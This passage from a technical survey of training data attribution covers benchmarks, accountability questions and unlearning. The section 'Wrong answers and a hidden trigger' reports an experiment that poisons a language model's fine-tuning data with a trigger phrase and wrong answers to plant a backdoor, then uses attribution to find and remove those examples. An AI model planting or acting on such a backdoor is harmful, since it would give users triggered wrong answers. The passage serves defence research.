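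Some of the missing references would take little compute to obtain. Gradient similarity predicts the effect of one training step, and taking that step is feasible even for a model with 8 billion parameters. Schoenegger and Roth could take one step on each of their 1,000 documents, restore the model after each step, and measure the actual changes in loss. This would show how much of the disagreement between gradients and the other families comes from error in the gradient prediction. Checking an influence function requires re-optimising the model for every document, which takes much more compute, and even with the small CIFAR-10 network it was unclear whether re-optimisation had measured the effect of a single photo.

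## What attribution benchmarks test

Few researchers can compute exact attributions, so they usually judge attribution methods by benchmarks. Each benchmark relies on a particular change to the training data, and a good result is evidence that a method can estimate the effects of that change.

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare predictions with retrained models from tests of how useful the scores are for a practical task. The first three tests in the table are of the first type.

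| Test | Change to the training data | A method does well if |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out correlation | Remove one example | Its scores match the measured changes |
| Linear datamodeling score | Remove a random share of the examples | Its summed scores put the retrained models in the right order |
| Brittleness test | Remove the highest-scoring examples | A few removals are enough to flip a prediction |
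| Fact tracing | Implicitly, remove every document that states a fact | Those documents rank highest |
| Bad-data detection | Corrupt some examples before training | The corrupted examples rank highest |

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) in 2023, and it has become one of the most common retraining tests. For one query, it works as follows:

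1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, $S_1, \dots, S_M$, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its behaviour on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the sums and the measured behaviours.

If $s_k(q)$ is the score of example $k$ and $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation, then

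$$\text{LDS}(q) = \rho\Big(\Big[\sum_{k\in S_j} s_k(q)\Big]_{j=1}^{M},\; \Big[B(q;\theta_{S_j})\Big]_{j=1}^{M}\Big).$$

An LDS of 1 means that the sums rank the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means that their ranking is uncorrelated with the right one. Papers usually report the average LDS over many queries.

Adding up the scores assumes that the effects of examples add up too. *RL-IF* (2026), which attributes the behaviour of reinforcement learning systems to their training data, acknowledges this assumption but uses LDS because the effects of single examples are too noisy to measure.

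*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) illustrates the problem with a case in which four of six subsets produce a behaviour and two don't. This pattern can arise with four documents, two from each of two sources, and a question that the model can answer only if it has seen both sources. Four of the six possible pairs of documents include both sources, so only those four let the model answer. By symmetry, all four documents have the same Shapley value, so every pair has the same sum and the sums can't identify which pairs let the model answer.

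A method that gave exact leave-one-out scores would fail this test on the two copies of one document from the section on removal. Both scores are 0, which predicts the same behaviour for every subset. But if each subset is a random half of a large dataset, about a quarter of the subsets lack both copies, and the behaviour disappears in those. Scores of ½ each give a rank correlation of 0.82, the highest that any additive scores can reach in this case.

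Adding a constant to every score also leaves LDS unchanged, because the subsets all have the same size and so every sum shifts by the same amount, which preserves the ranking. Upweighting and mixture scores differ only by a constant, so they always get the same LDS, even when some examples have a positive score under one and a negative score under the other. A high LDS therefore doesn't justify a rule such as "delete every example with a negative score".

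The size of the subsets also matters. An example's effect depends on what else is in the training data, so removing 1% of the data and removing half are different tests. If effects added up exactly and training had no randomness, size would not matter, because the Pearson correlation over all subsets of a given size would equal the correlation between the scores and the true effects across the training examples.

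A benchmark that removes 1% of the training data leaves the dataset nearly intact, so it measures something close to the leave-one-out effect. If it removes half the data, it measures what an example adds to a random half, which is closer to what a Shapley value or a datamodel fitted to half-sized subsets measures.

One practical reason for removing half the training data is that it makes the data's effects easier to distinguish from noise. If the effects of individual examples add up, the variance they cause between subsets is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of data kept, so it is about 25 times larger when each subset keeps half the data than when it keeps 99%. If random differences between training runs cause as much variance as the data do, even a perfect predictor of the average behaviour has a Pearson correlation of only 0.71 with the behaviour measured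 in single runs.

Hong reduces this noise by training several models on each subset and averaging them. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines LDS using the expected output over training runs and derives a correction for the noise that remains.

### A near-perfect score on GPT-2

*Bergson* compares four methods on GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on WikiText. MAGIC follows each example's effect exactly through the training run, and SOURCE approximates that calculation from a few checkpoints. The other two, EK-FAC and TrackStar, are influence functions. EK-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer, and TrackStar compresses the gradients to save storage. The comparison uses 50 queries and 400 retrained models.

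| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 |

The paper doesn't state how much of the data each retraining left out. It follows the set-up of Ilyas and Engstrom, whose experiments included removing 1% and 20% of the data. With 1% removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods.

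The result is strong evidence that MAGIC predicts how this fine-tuning run responds to small random removals. The margin over the other methods is harder to interpret because MAGIC predicts the response of one run with its randomness fixed, while SOURCE, for example, estimates an average over batch orders. Some of the gap between 0.387 and 0.983 may come from this difference in targets. Averaging the retrained outputs over many seeds would show how much.

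MAGIC's score also provides little evidence about removing related documents together. If each retraining leaves out a random 1% of the data, the chance that it leaves out both copies of a duplicated document is one in 10,000. Among 400 retrained models, we would expect 0.04 such cases. Leaving out a random half would give about 100, but the chance of leaving out all 20 documents by one author would still be only about one in a million.

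LDS also does not check the size of the predicted effects. Ilyas and Engstrom checked this separately and found that MAGIC's predictions closely matched the actual losses in absolute terms. The predictions of EK-FAC and of TRAK, a method that compresses gradients by random projection, were so far off that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to show them on the same plot.

### Tests that remove half the data

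*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) uses nearly the same model and text as *Bergson*, but each of its 100 subsets keeps only half of the training data. An LDS from this test isn't comparable with one from a test that removes 1% of the data, even for the same method.

*FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) also uses subsets that each keep half of the data, with 64 drawn from a collection of paintings used to fine-tune an image generator. Its method compares images by their appearance and by facts about art history, such as the artist's movement and teachers, without using the generator. For real paintings in the smaller of two datasets, it had an LDS of 0.291, compared with 0.273 for the better of two versions of TRAK and 0.408 for the better of two versions of DAS, the gradient-based baseline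 from the section on unlearning.

Similar pictures probably have similar effects on a generator, so appearance alone can predict some of what retraining does. This makes the method useful when nobody outside the company has access to the model. But it would give the same scores for any generator that produced the same picture, however that generator learned from the paintings. A method can therefore get a moderately high LDS while ignoring how the model was trained.

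For models too large to retrain, Heo and colleagues measure agreement with EK-FAC instead. They justify this by comparing 28 configurations on GPT-2, where those that agreed more closely with EK-FAC on the top 20 examples tended to have a higher LDS (rank correlation 0.95). Agreement with EK-FAC is a reasonable way to choose among compressed versions of an influence function, which is how they use it, but it would be a poor way to judge a method with a different target. In the *Bergson* comparison, MAGIC predicted retraining far better than EK-FAC did, so its scores must differ greatly from EK-FAC's, and it would do poorly on a test of agreement with EK-FAC.

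### Removing the top of the ranking

Removing random subsets rarely shows what happens when someone removes the data a method picks out. Heo and colleagues test this separately by removing between 50 and 300 of the highest-ranked examples and measuring how much worse the retrained model predicts text. In addition to the single removals described earlier, *LoRIF* removes whole groups to test separately whether the ranking is useful for selecting data.

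*Bergson* includes a test of this kind on safety data. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text related to hazardous biology and used MAGIC to score individual tokens (words or word fragments) for their effect on a biosecurity exam. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that mattered most according to the scores raised the loss on the exam by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

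This shows that the top of the ranking contains tokens that matter as a group. It doesn't test the other 90%, and because the experiment removes the whole top tenth at once, a method could pass while ordering those tokens badly. The brittleness test described in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) has the same limitation. It counts how many of the most influential examples one must remove to flip a prediction.

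### Finding the documents that state a fact

Fact tracing tests attribution methods without retraining. The model answers a factual question, and a method passes if it ranks the training documents that state the answer above all others. The test assumes that these documents are the ones responsible for the model's answer.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* makes this assumption safer by inventing the facts. Its benchmark, CATT, fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about these facts, which the model can't have learned earlier. One task uses made-up functions that each return a fixed value, and the other uses made-up rules, such as which queue a stalled vehicle belongs in. The test questions use wording that doesn't appear in the documents about the fact being tested.

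CATT varies one property of the data at a time. The main measure is recall. If $N$ documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that appear among the method's top $N$. On the function task, with 50 facts, raising $N$ from 1 to 50 reduced TRAK's recall from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. On the rule task, none of them exceeded 0.32.

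The experimenters also added distractors, documents that copy the format of the test question but concern an unrelated function. These reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. BM25, the word-matching search method, did well throughout because the question and its supporting documents share rare words, such as the function's name.

### What raised recall

CATT's creators trace the failures to dilution. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and standard methods average over all of them. The usual training loss makes this worse. If the model gives probability $p$ to the correct token, that loss (the cross-entropy) is $-\log p$. The paper replaces it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gradients of the two losses are related by

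$$\nabla(\text{cross-entropy}) = (1-p)\,\nabla(\text{negative log-odds}).$$

Cross-entropy multiplies a token's gradient by 0.01 when the model predicts that token with 99% confidence, and by 0.5 when the confidence is 50%. A well-trained model is often confident about the tokens that state the fact, so these tokens contribute little to the score.

The second change is to score a document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. The paper shows the effect of each change for gradient similarity on the function task, with 50 documents per fact and distractors:

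| Loss used for the gradients | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. The new loss alone doesn't account for that gain.

Both changes also alter the perturbation. The developers trained the model on cross-entropy over whole documents, so the original score estimates the effect of giving a document more weight in the actual training. The new score estimates the effect of giving weight to a different loss on ten tokens that depend on the query. (Changing the loss on the question itself doesn't affect the ranking, because the answer is a single token and the change multiplies every document's score by the same number.) The higher recall therefore shows that a different perturbation is better for finding documents that state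 a fact, not that the old scores were bad estimates of the effect of extra weight.

The new loss also appears to help with removal. On FTRACE-TREX, an existing fact-tracing benchmark, the experimenters removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model eight times. At the largest removal, using the negative log-odds increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Using both changes increased it from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. The restriction to ten tokens mattered much less than it had on CATT, changing the result by at most six points in either direction.

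A plausible explanation is that a model has almost nothing left to learn from a document it already predicts confidently, so giving that document slightly more weight at the end of training hardly changes the model, although it might never have learned the fact without the document. Dividing out the factor $1-p$ restores some of the document's credit.

### Support and influence can come apart

When 50 documents state a fact, each may have an exact leave-one-out score close to zero, as the two copies of one document did. A method that estimated these scores accurately could therefore have poor recall. Some of the fall in recall on CATT may reflect the small effect of removing any single document, rather than an error in the method. The gains from changing the loss and the scoring show that the gradients contained enough information to find the supporting documents, but not that any one of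 those documents was necessary.

The distractors teach the model the format of the test question, and a model that had never seen that format might answer less reliably. If so, a high score for a distractor would correctly reflect its influence, but the benchmark would count it as an error. Retraining without the distractors and asking the same questions would show whether they affect the answers.

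The benchmark's labels match one kind of removal well, where all the documents that state the invented fact are removed together. Since nothing else in the training data states the fact, this should remove the model's knowledge of it. High recall on CATT is good evidence that a method can find such a set of documents, but much weaker evidence about how to divide credit among them.

### Why word matching wins some benchmarks

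BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some fact-tracing benchmarks and loses to them on others, including *DATE-LM* (2025). *DATE-LM* tests how well attribution methods for language models select training data, filter toxic or biased data, and trace facts. Its tracing task was designed to reduce the advantage that word matching had in earlier tests. No method was best at everything, simple baselines were sometimes good enough, and the results depended heavily on how the test was designed.

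The amount of shared wording probably explains much of this. A question about a made-up function contains a name that appears only in the relevant documents, so matching words is almost enough to solve the task. Word matching is less effective when the documents are paraphrased or when irrelevant documents use the same names. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* points out that the existing benchmarks also differ in their training data, questions and tasks, so comparing their results can't isolate the cause.

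BM25 is a useful control because it doesn't use the model, so it would give a document the same score if the model had never trained on it. When BM25 does well, the benchmark is measuring something detectable from the text alone. That may be what an investigator wants when searching for documents that mention a topic, but the text alone can't establish that those documents changed the model.

### Finding wrong labels

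Other benchmarks plant bad examples in the training data and check whether a method finds them. Li and colleagues mislabelled some of 45,000 CIFAR-10 photos and trained an image classifier on the full set. They ranked the photos by their estimated harm to the classifier's performance on 5,000 correctly labelled photos.

The table gives the average precision for combinations of three methods and three measured behaviours when 20% of the labels were wrong. The methods were gradient similarity, TracIn (which adds up gradient similarities over checkpoints) and LiSSA (an influence function with an iterative solver). A random order scores about 0.20, and a perfect one scores 1.

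| Method | Loss | Logit of the correct label | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| LiSSA | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

LiSSA ranks first and TracIn last when the measured behaviour is the loss, but TracIn ranks first when it is the logit. If a benchmark's measured behaviour is fixed in advance, that choice therefore partly determines which method ranks first.

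The best behaviour also depends on how far down the ranking one looks. When gradient similarity used the logit, 99.5% of the photos in the top 1% of its ranking had wrong labels, compared with 84.3% when it used the loss. In the top 10%, the figures were 38.9% with the logit and 51.1% with the loss. The logit is therefore the better choice for someone who can inspect only a few hundred photos, but not for someone who plans to clean the whole dataset.

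The method matters more on some networks than on others. TracIn with the logit worked well on all four networks tested, with an average precision of 0.602 to 0.801. LiSSA's best result on one of them, MobileNetV2, was 0.237, barely better than a random order.

Li and colleagues then removed the top 10% of each ranking and retrained. Test accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points for TracIn with the logit, 2.2 points for LiSSA with the hard margin, and 1.1 points for TracIn with the loss. Removing a random 10% lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, so the best ranking did almost five points better than random removal.

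Some of the smaller differences are less convincing. Removing a random 1% of the photos lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, more than removing a random 5% or 10% did. Li and colleagues attribute the unstable results at 1% to the small, noisy extreme of each ranking, but random selection doesn't use a ranking. Something besides the missing photos must have affected the retrained models, so it is safer to compare each result with random removal of the same size than with the original model.

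### Wrong answers and a hidden trigger

The choice of behaviour mattered even more for language models. Li and colleagues compared four measured behaviours on the Qwen3-8B model from the previous section. Its science questions, from the ScienceQA dataset, included wrong answers and mismatched explanations. Attribution scores based on the answer's logit, or on its margin over the other choices, identified the wrong answers with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the method. Scores based on the loss on the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

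For mismatched explanations, the order reversed. Gradient similarity scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. Using the loss over the whole response made the bad explanations easier to find than the wrong answers, probably because of the same dilution that CATT found on the training-document side.

The final experiment used a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears. Of 5,000 training examples, 500 had a trigger phrase, the heading "Review Set" and a wrong answer. Another 500 had the same kind of trigger, the heading "Practice Set" and the right answer. After fine-tuning, the model gave the wrong target answer to 80.9% of new questions with the trigger and the "Review Set" heading, and answered about 94% of the control questions correctly.

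A good method should find the 500 poisoned examples without also selecting the harmless ones that share the trigger. Li and colleagues removed the 500 highest-ranked examples, a tenth of the data, and fine-tuned the model again.

| Ranking used for the removal | Average precision | Share of poisoned examples removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.105 | 10.5% | 80.9% |
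| Gradient similarity, answer logit | 0.221 | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| TracIn, explanation loss | 0.104 | 11.3% | 79.5% |
| TracIn, whole-response loss | 0.481 | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 0.782 | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 0.872 | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| All poisoned examples | – | 100% | 5.0% |

TracIn with the answer logit disabled the backdoor almost as effectively as removing every poisoned example did. It cut the attack success rate from 0.809 to 0.053, and accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

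The result doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate, because the effects of the poisoned examples aren't additive. Removing 22% of them had almost no effect, while removing 75% worked as well as removing them all. The remaining 125 or so were too few to teach the model the rule. Removing any single poisoned example would probably have changed nothing, so a method that estimated leave-one-out effects perfectly might have scored them all near zero and failed the test.

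The intermediate results are also noisy. The 56.3% for the whole-response loss is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 35 points. In another case, removing only 11% of the poisoned examples lowered the average attack success to 62.0%, with a standard deviation of 29 points, although other rankings that removed about as many had no such effect. More retraining runs would show whether the selected data or chance caused these drops.

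The query also has to contain the behaviour. When Li and colleagues left out the trigger or measured support for the correct answer instead of the wrong one, no combination of method and behaviour had an average precision above 0.309. An investigator who knew the model sometimes gave wrong answers, but not what triggered them, would probably have missed most of the poisoned examples.

The best combination also did not perform well on every model. TracIn with the answer logit scored 0.855 on Gemma-2-9B but only 0.464 on Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned the backdoor less thoroughly. On Llama, simply comparing the model's internal states scored 0.626 on average, but its results varied widely between runs.

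## Which perturbation answers which accountability question

When a model causes harm, a victim asks whether it would have happened without a certain document, and an engineer asks what to fix. When a model makes money from someone's work, the author asks what share of the revenue they should get. These questions concern different changes to the training data, so no single score is enough to answer them all. In the framework of Li and colleagues, each question needs its own measured behaviour, perturbation and counterfactual training process.

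| Question | Measured behaviour | Perturbation | Counterfactual training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it have happened without this data? | Whether the output occurs | Remove all the data the claim covers, including copies | Repeat the original training, ideally with the same random numbers |
| Who should share credit or payment? | Whatever the money is for | Add each owner's data to many different subsets | Retrain on each subset |
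| What should we change now? | Rate of the bad behaviour, plus side effects | The planned repair | The training that the repair involves |
| Does the model still carry deleted data? | Several, including the loss on the deleted record | Remove the record | Retrain from scratch many times |
| Was the choice of sources at fault? | Rate of harm over the expected uses | Replace the source with a realistic alternative | Retrain from scratch and average over runs |

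### Would it have happened without this data?

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which something causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Removing training data and retraining the model is the obvious way to apply this test, but which data to remove depends on the claim. If a newspaper complains about an article, removing only the newspaper's own page leaves the copies on other websites, so the result measures the effect of that page rather than the effect of the article.

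The measured behaviour should be whether the output occurs, and the loss is a poor substitute. Suppose a model gives a false accusation a probability of 0.6 with a document and 0.55 without it, and always picks its most probable answer. The document gets a positive score for the accusation's log probability, but the model would have made the accusation without it. Influence functions can also make the opposite error, giving a document an influence of zero when the behaviour disappears only if the document is completely removed.

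Random variation between training runs makes the question harder. Suppose experimenters retrain a company's model many times, and the accusation appears in 90% of runs with the document and 60% of runs without it. The company's own model was trained with the document and made the accusation, so it belongs with the 90%. Removing the document would have prevented the accusation in at least 30 of every 90 such runs, because the rate falls by 30 points, and in at most 40, because only 40% of runs without the document avoid the accusation. The chance that the document was a but-for cause in the company's model is therefore between 33% and 44%.

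A civil court that requires causation to be more likely than not would reject this claim, even though the document raised the rate of accusations by half. Retraining without the document but with the original random numbers can narrow the range, because it directly shows what the company's own model would have done, but more retraining with fresh random numbers can't.

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes a but-for test for copyright, under which an output infringes on a work if the system could not have generated the output without that work in its training data. Current law mostly looks for substantial similarity between an output and a protected work, which leaves authors with little protection against imitations of their style. The paper represents works as points in space, and one of its example systems can generate anything that lies between existing works.

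Suppose the works lie on a line at 0, 3 and 9, so that the system can generate everything from 0 to 9. Without the work at 9, it could generate only outputs from 0 to 3, so every output above 3 infringes on that work. Every output below 3 infringes on the work at 0, which leaves 3 as the only permissible output. If someone publishes a work at 8, everything from 3 to 8 becomes permissible, because the system could generate those outputs without the work at 9.

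Liang and Lu prove a general version of this. If very unusual works are exponentially rare, the permissible share of what the system can generate approaches 100% as the collection grows. If such works are more common, some outputs may still depend on single works however large the collection grows. The test therefore protects highly original authors but offers little protection to authors in a crowded genre, even if the system could not write in that genre without their combined work.

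The test is also harder to apply to a language model than to points on a line. A language model usually gives every possible text some probability, so we have to choose a probability below which we say the model "could not have generated" a text.

### When several causes each suffice

The crowded genre illustrates a familiar problem with the but-for test. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither is a but-for cause. The same problem arises when two copies of a document each have a leave-one-out score of zero.

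Under the NESS test from tort law, however, each fire is a cause. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing harm in systems of several AI agents, describes a NESS cause as a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Each fire qualifies because it forms a sufficient set by itself.

NESS determines only whether a factor is a cause. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) defines degrees of responsibility. A cause's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Factors that aren't causes have a degree of zero. If a candidate wins 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each vote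 has a responsibility of $1/6$.

Suppose a model's training set contains document A, which gives a whole trade secret, and documents B and C, which give half each. The model reveals the secret if its training data contain A or both B and C.

| Document | Leave-one-out score | NESS cause | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Yes | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| B | 0 | Yes | 1/2 | 1/6 |
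| C | 0 | Yes | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Removing any one document changes nothing, because A alone is enough and so are B and C together. Each document does make a difference once a particular other one has been removed, so all three have a responsibility of ½. The Shapley value is higher for A than for B or C because it averages each document's effect over all orders of adding them. A makes a difference in the two-thirds of orders where it isn't added last, while B does so only in the order C, B, A.

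In cases like this, where more data can switch a behaviour on but never off, a document has a positive Shapley value exactly when it is a NESS cause. Both require a set of documents that produces the behaviour when the document is included but not when it is left out. *AUDITA* proves that a factor is a NESS cause exactly when it belongs to some minimal set whose joint removal stops the outcome. Here those sets are A with B, and A with C. A document's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it. The attribution method closest to this measure is therefore to search for a small group of examples whose removal flips a prediction, as Ilyas and colleagues did with datamodels.

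The NESS test seems too broad for web-scale training data. Almost any page on a topic could complete some sufficient set, so millions of pages might count as causes. The degree of responsibility is more useful there because it shrinks as the number of substitutes grows.

### Who should share credit or payment?

The payments from a royalty pool have to add up to the money in it. In the trade-secret example, the leave-one-out scores add up to 0 and the degrees of responsibility to 1.5, but the Shapley values add up to 1. This makes the Shapley value the natural choice for dividing a pool. Mixture scores would be a particularly odd choice because they average to zero over the training set, so contributors with negative scores would have to pay into the pool.

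The measured behaviour should match the source of the money. If the pool comes from subscriptions, the measured behaviour should be the quality of the model's answers to a wide range of requests. If the pool comes from one generated song, the probability of that song is a better fit.

The division also depends on whether the players are documents or owners. If one publisher owns both B and C, counting by document gives the publisher a third of the pool. Counting by owner gives it half, because B and C together are enough to produce the behaviour, and so is A alone. Counting by document also lets the owner of A raise their share from two thirds to five sixths by uploading a second copy. Counting by owner removes that incentive but creates one to register as several owners.

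Leave-one-out is more useful when a company is negotiating a licence with a data owner. The company wants to know what it would lose if only that owner refused, so it should remove all of the owner's data and retrain. If other owners can supply equivalent data, the loss may be close to zero. The loss is a reasonable guide to the owner's bargaining power, but not to the combined value of all the owners' data.

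### Naming the sources of one answer

Giving credit can also mean naming a source without paying for it. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, study a formal rule for this, called counterfactual credit attribution (CCA), which Livni, Moran and colleagues proposed in 2024. The model returns an answer together with a credit set, a list of the documents it credits. For every document, one of two conditions must hold:

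- The model always credits the document.
- When the model doesn't credit the document, its results have almost the same distribution as they would if the document were absent.

Let $P$ be the distribution of uncredited results and $Q$ the distribution with the document absent. "Almost the same" means that for every event $E$,

$$P(E) \le e^{\varepsilon} Q(E) + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad Q(E) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(E) + \delta.$$

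Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a result, uses the same measure of closeness.

CCA removes one document and measures the whole distribution of results. Cohen and Zhang apply the rule to a database that the model consults while answering, not to its training data, so the counterfactual needs no retraining. Like the but-for test, the rule fails on duplicates, because it doesn't require the model to credit either of two identical documents.

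Language models write one token at a time, but Cohen and Zhang prove that the complete text can violate the rule even when each token obeys it and the credits are then combined. Their counterexample is a model that writes two letters and has at most one document in its database. The table uses a probability of 1% for the rare first letter.

| Step | With the document | Without the document |
|---|---|---|
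| First letter | a (1%) or b (99%), no credit | a (1%) or b (99%) |
| Second letter after a | a with credit or b without credit, equally likely | b |
| Second letter after b | a, always with credit | a |

Every step obeys the rule exactly. After an a, the uncredited letter is always b, just as it would be without the document. After a b, the model always credits the document. But the only complete text without credit is "ab", which the model would write just 1% of the time without the document. The rule fails for the whole text because the second step can go uncredited only if the first letter was a.

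Cohen and Zhang also consider adding credit to an existing model without changing its answers. They prove that for some models, this takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the answer. The result applies when $\delta = 0$ and the method can only query the model from outside. It holds even if the method is allowed an error of almost 50 percentage points in how often it credits a document.

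The models in this proof output random bits and contain a secret string. The document affects only the last bit, and only when all the earlier bits match the secret. Finding the secret requires trying exponentially many strings.

In these models, the rule can also require credit where it makes little sense. Suppose the secret has 20 bits, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0, and the document lowers the probability of a final 0 after the secret from ½ to ¼. The document then halves how often the secret followed by 0 appears, but the rule requires this string to be exactly as common among uncredited answers as it would be without the document. Meeting that requirement means crediting the document in at least half of all answers, even though it affects only about one answer in a million.

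Cohen and Zhang take this as a sign that CCA may be the wrong definition, or that it needs relaxing. With a very small positive $\delta$, the model would not be required to give credit here, but they leave open whether this would remove the difficulties in general.

### What should we change now?

An engineer repairing a model needs to know what the repair will do, so the best perturbation to study is the repair itself. If the plan is to filter the data and retrain from scratch, removal and retraining is the right reference. If the plan is a short round of further training, the engineer should start from the current model, because retraining from scratch would produce a model they don't plan to build. For a new training run with a fixed budget, mixture scores are a better fit. If the engineer can edit examples, they should directly estimate the effect of rewriting, because it can be large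 even where deletion has little effect.

Tracing how a behaviour arose can lead to the wrong repair. In a backdoor attack, retraining without most of the poisoned examples can disable the backdoor, even though removing any one of them makes no difference. Li and colleagues recommend comparing several measured behaviours for the task and, where possible, intervening on the selected examples to confirm the selection.

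Sometimes it is best to change a whole stage of development. Developers usually build a language model by pretraining it on a large general collection of text, then fine-tuning it, then training it to behave as they want. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the final model would have behaved if the updates from one stage had been skipped but all the later ones had still been carried out. The stage's score is the actual model's performance minus the counterfactual model's, so a positive score means that the stage raised performance.

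They avoid retraining by following each update forward:

1. Record how the update changed the parameters and the momentum, the part of the optimiser's state that carries over past gradients.
2. Use the Hessian at each later step to estimate how much of that change survives to the end of training.
3. Multiply the surviving change in the parameters by the gradient of the measured behaviour.
4. Add up the results for all the updates in the stage.

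The first two steps don't involve the query, so one calculation serves any number of queries.

The sum in the last step leaves out interactions between updates. For example, the three-number model starts at $t = 0$ and moves to 2 and then 3 in two steps, each of which can be treated as a stage. Without the second step, $t$ would end at 2. Without the first, the second step would move $t$ from 0 to 2. Each stage therefore has a score of +1, but skipping both lowers the final $t$ by 3. The scores add up to only 2 because the second step moves $t$ by 2 instead of 1 when the first is skipped.

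Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of their estimate:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{L_\gamma D^2}{2}\, e^{2\eta\Lambda(K-s)}.$$

Here $D$ is the total size of the immediate changes that the stage made, $\eta$ is the largest learning rate, and $\Lambda$ describes how fast small differences grow during training. $K - s$ is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, and $L_\gamma$ collects constants that describe the smoothness of the loss and the measured behaviour. The limit grows exponentially with $K - s$, so the guarantee is weakest for early stages such as pretraining.

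The estimates were tested on models trained in three stages, each on a different kind of data, by retraining without each stage. The table gives the correlation between estimated and actual effects across test examples.

| Data | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

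The estimates for faces improve with each stage, as expected from the upper limit on their error, but for X-rays the last stage has the lowest correlation. An upper limit doesn't determine the order of the actual errors, so it can't replace this kind of test.

In another experiment, a model learned to recognise blond hair from photos in which hair colour was correlated with gender. Zhang and colleagues divided training into ten stages and scored each for its effect on predicting gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, and retraining without the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086. The scores therefore helped locate when in training the model learned the unwanted association.

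A stage's score reflects both its data and its training settings. When the learning rate dropped to a tenth partway through a run on handwritten digits, the later updates got lower scores. So a bad score for fine-tuning is not enough reason to blame whoever supplied the fine-tuning data. In a test with poisoned examples, the method was also worse at finding them when they were spread evenly over all batches. Zhang and colleagues present the scores as a way to decide which stages to inspect, not as an automatic remedy.

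### Does the model still carry deleted data?

Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR let people ask companies to delete their personal data. If a company responds by applying unlearning, the natural reference is a collection of models retrained without the record, and the unlearned model should behave like a typical member of that collection. The perturbation is removal, but the retrained models are compared with the unlearned model rather than the one that existed before the request.

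The measured behaviours should include the loss on the record itself and the model's ability to reproduce that record. One behaviour is rarely enough. In the three-number model, for example, deleting the 0 leaves the loss on the query 5 unchanged, so an auditor who checked only that loss would conclude that the company had deleted the 0 even if it had done nothing.

The experiment with near-copies showed that a model may still have memorized a record that has a low removal score. A low loss on the record doesn't prove memorization either, because if the text is predictable, models that weren't trained on it will also have a low loss. The auditor therefore needs retrained models for comparison, or at least smaller models that take less compute to train.

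Membership inference, which needs less compute, uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a record was in the training data. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that it supports a claim about membership, not about permission or influence. The paper also reports that, on the DWBench benchmark, a method can look reliable for one claimant but produce false claims when many owners test the same model. If the false-positive rate is 1% and a thousand owners whose data the developer never used each run the test, about ten of them would make false claims.

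### Was the developer's choice of sources at fault?

A developer chooses data sources before anyone knows how training will turn out, so averaging over many training runs from scratch is a better way to judge that choice than studying the one model that resulted. The measured behaviour should be the rate of harm across the uses the developer could expect, not the single output that prompted the complaint.

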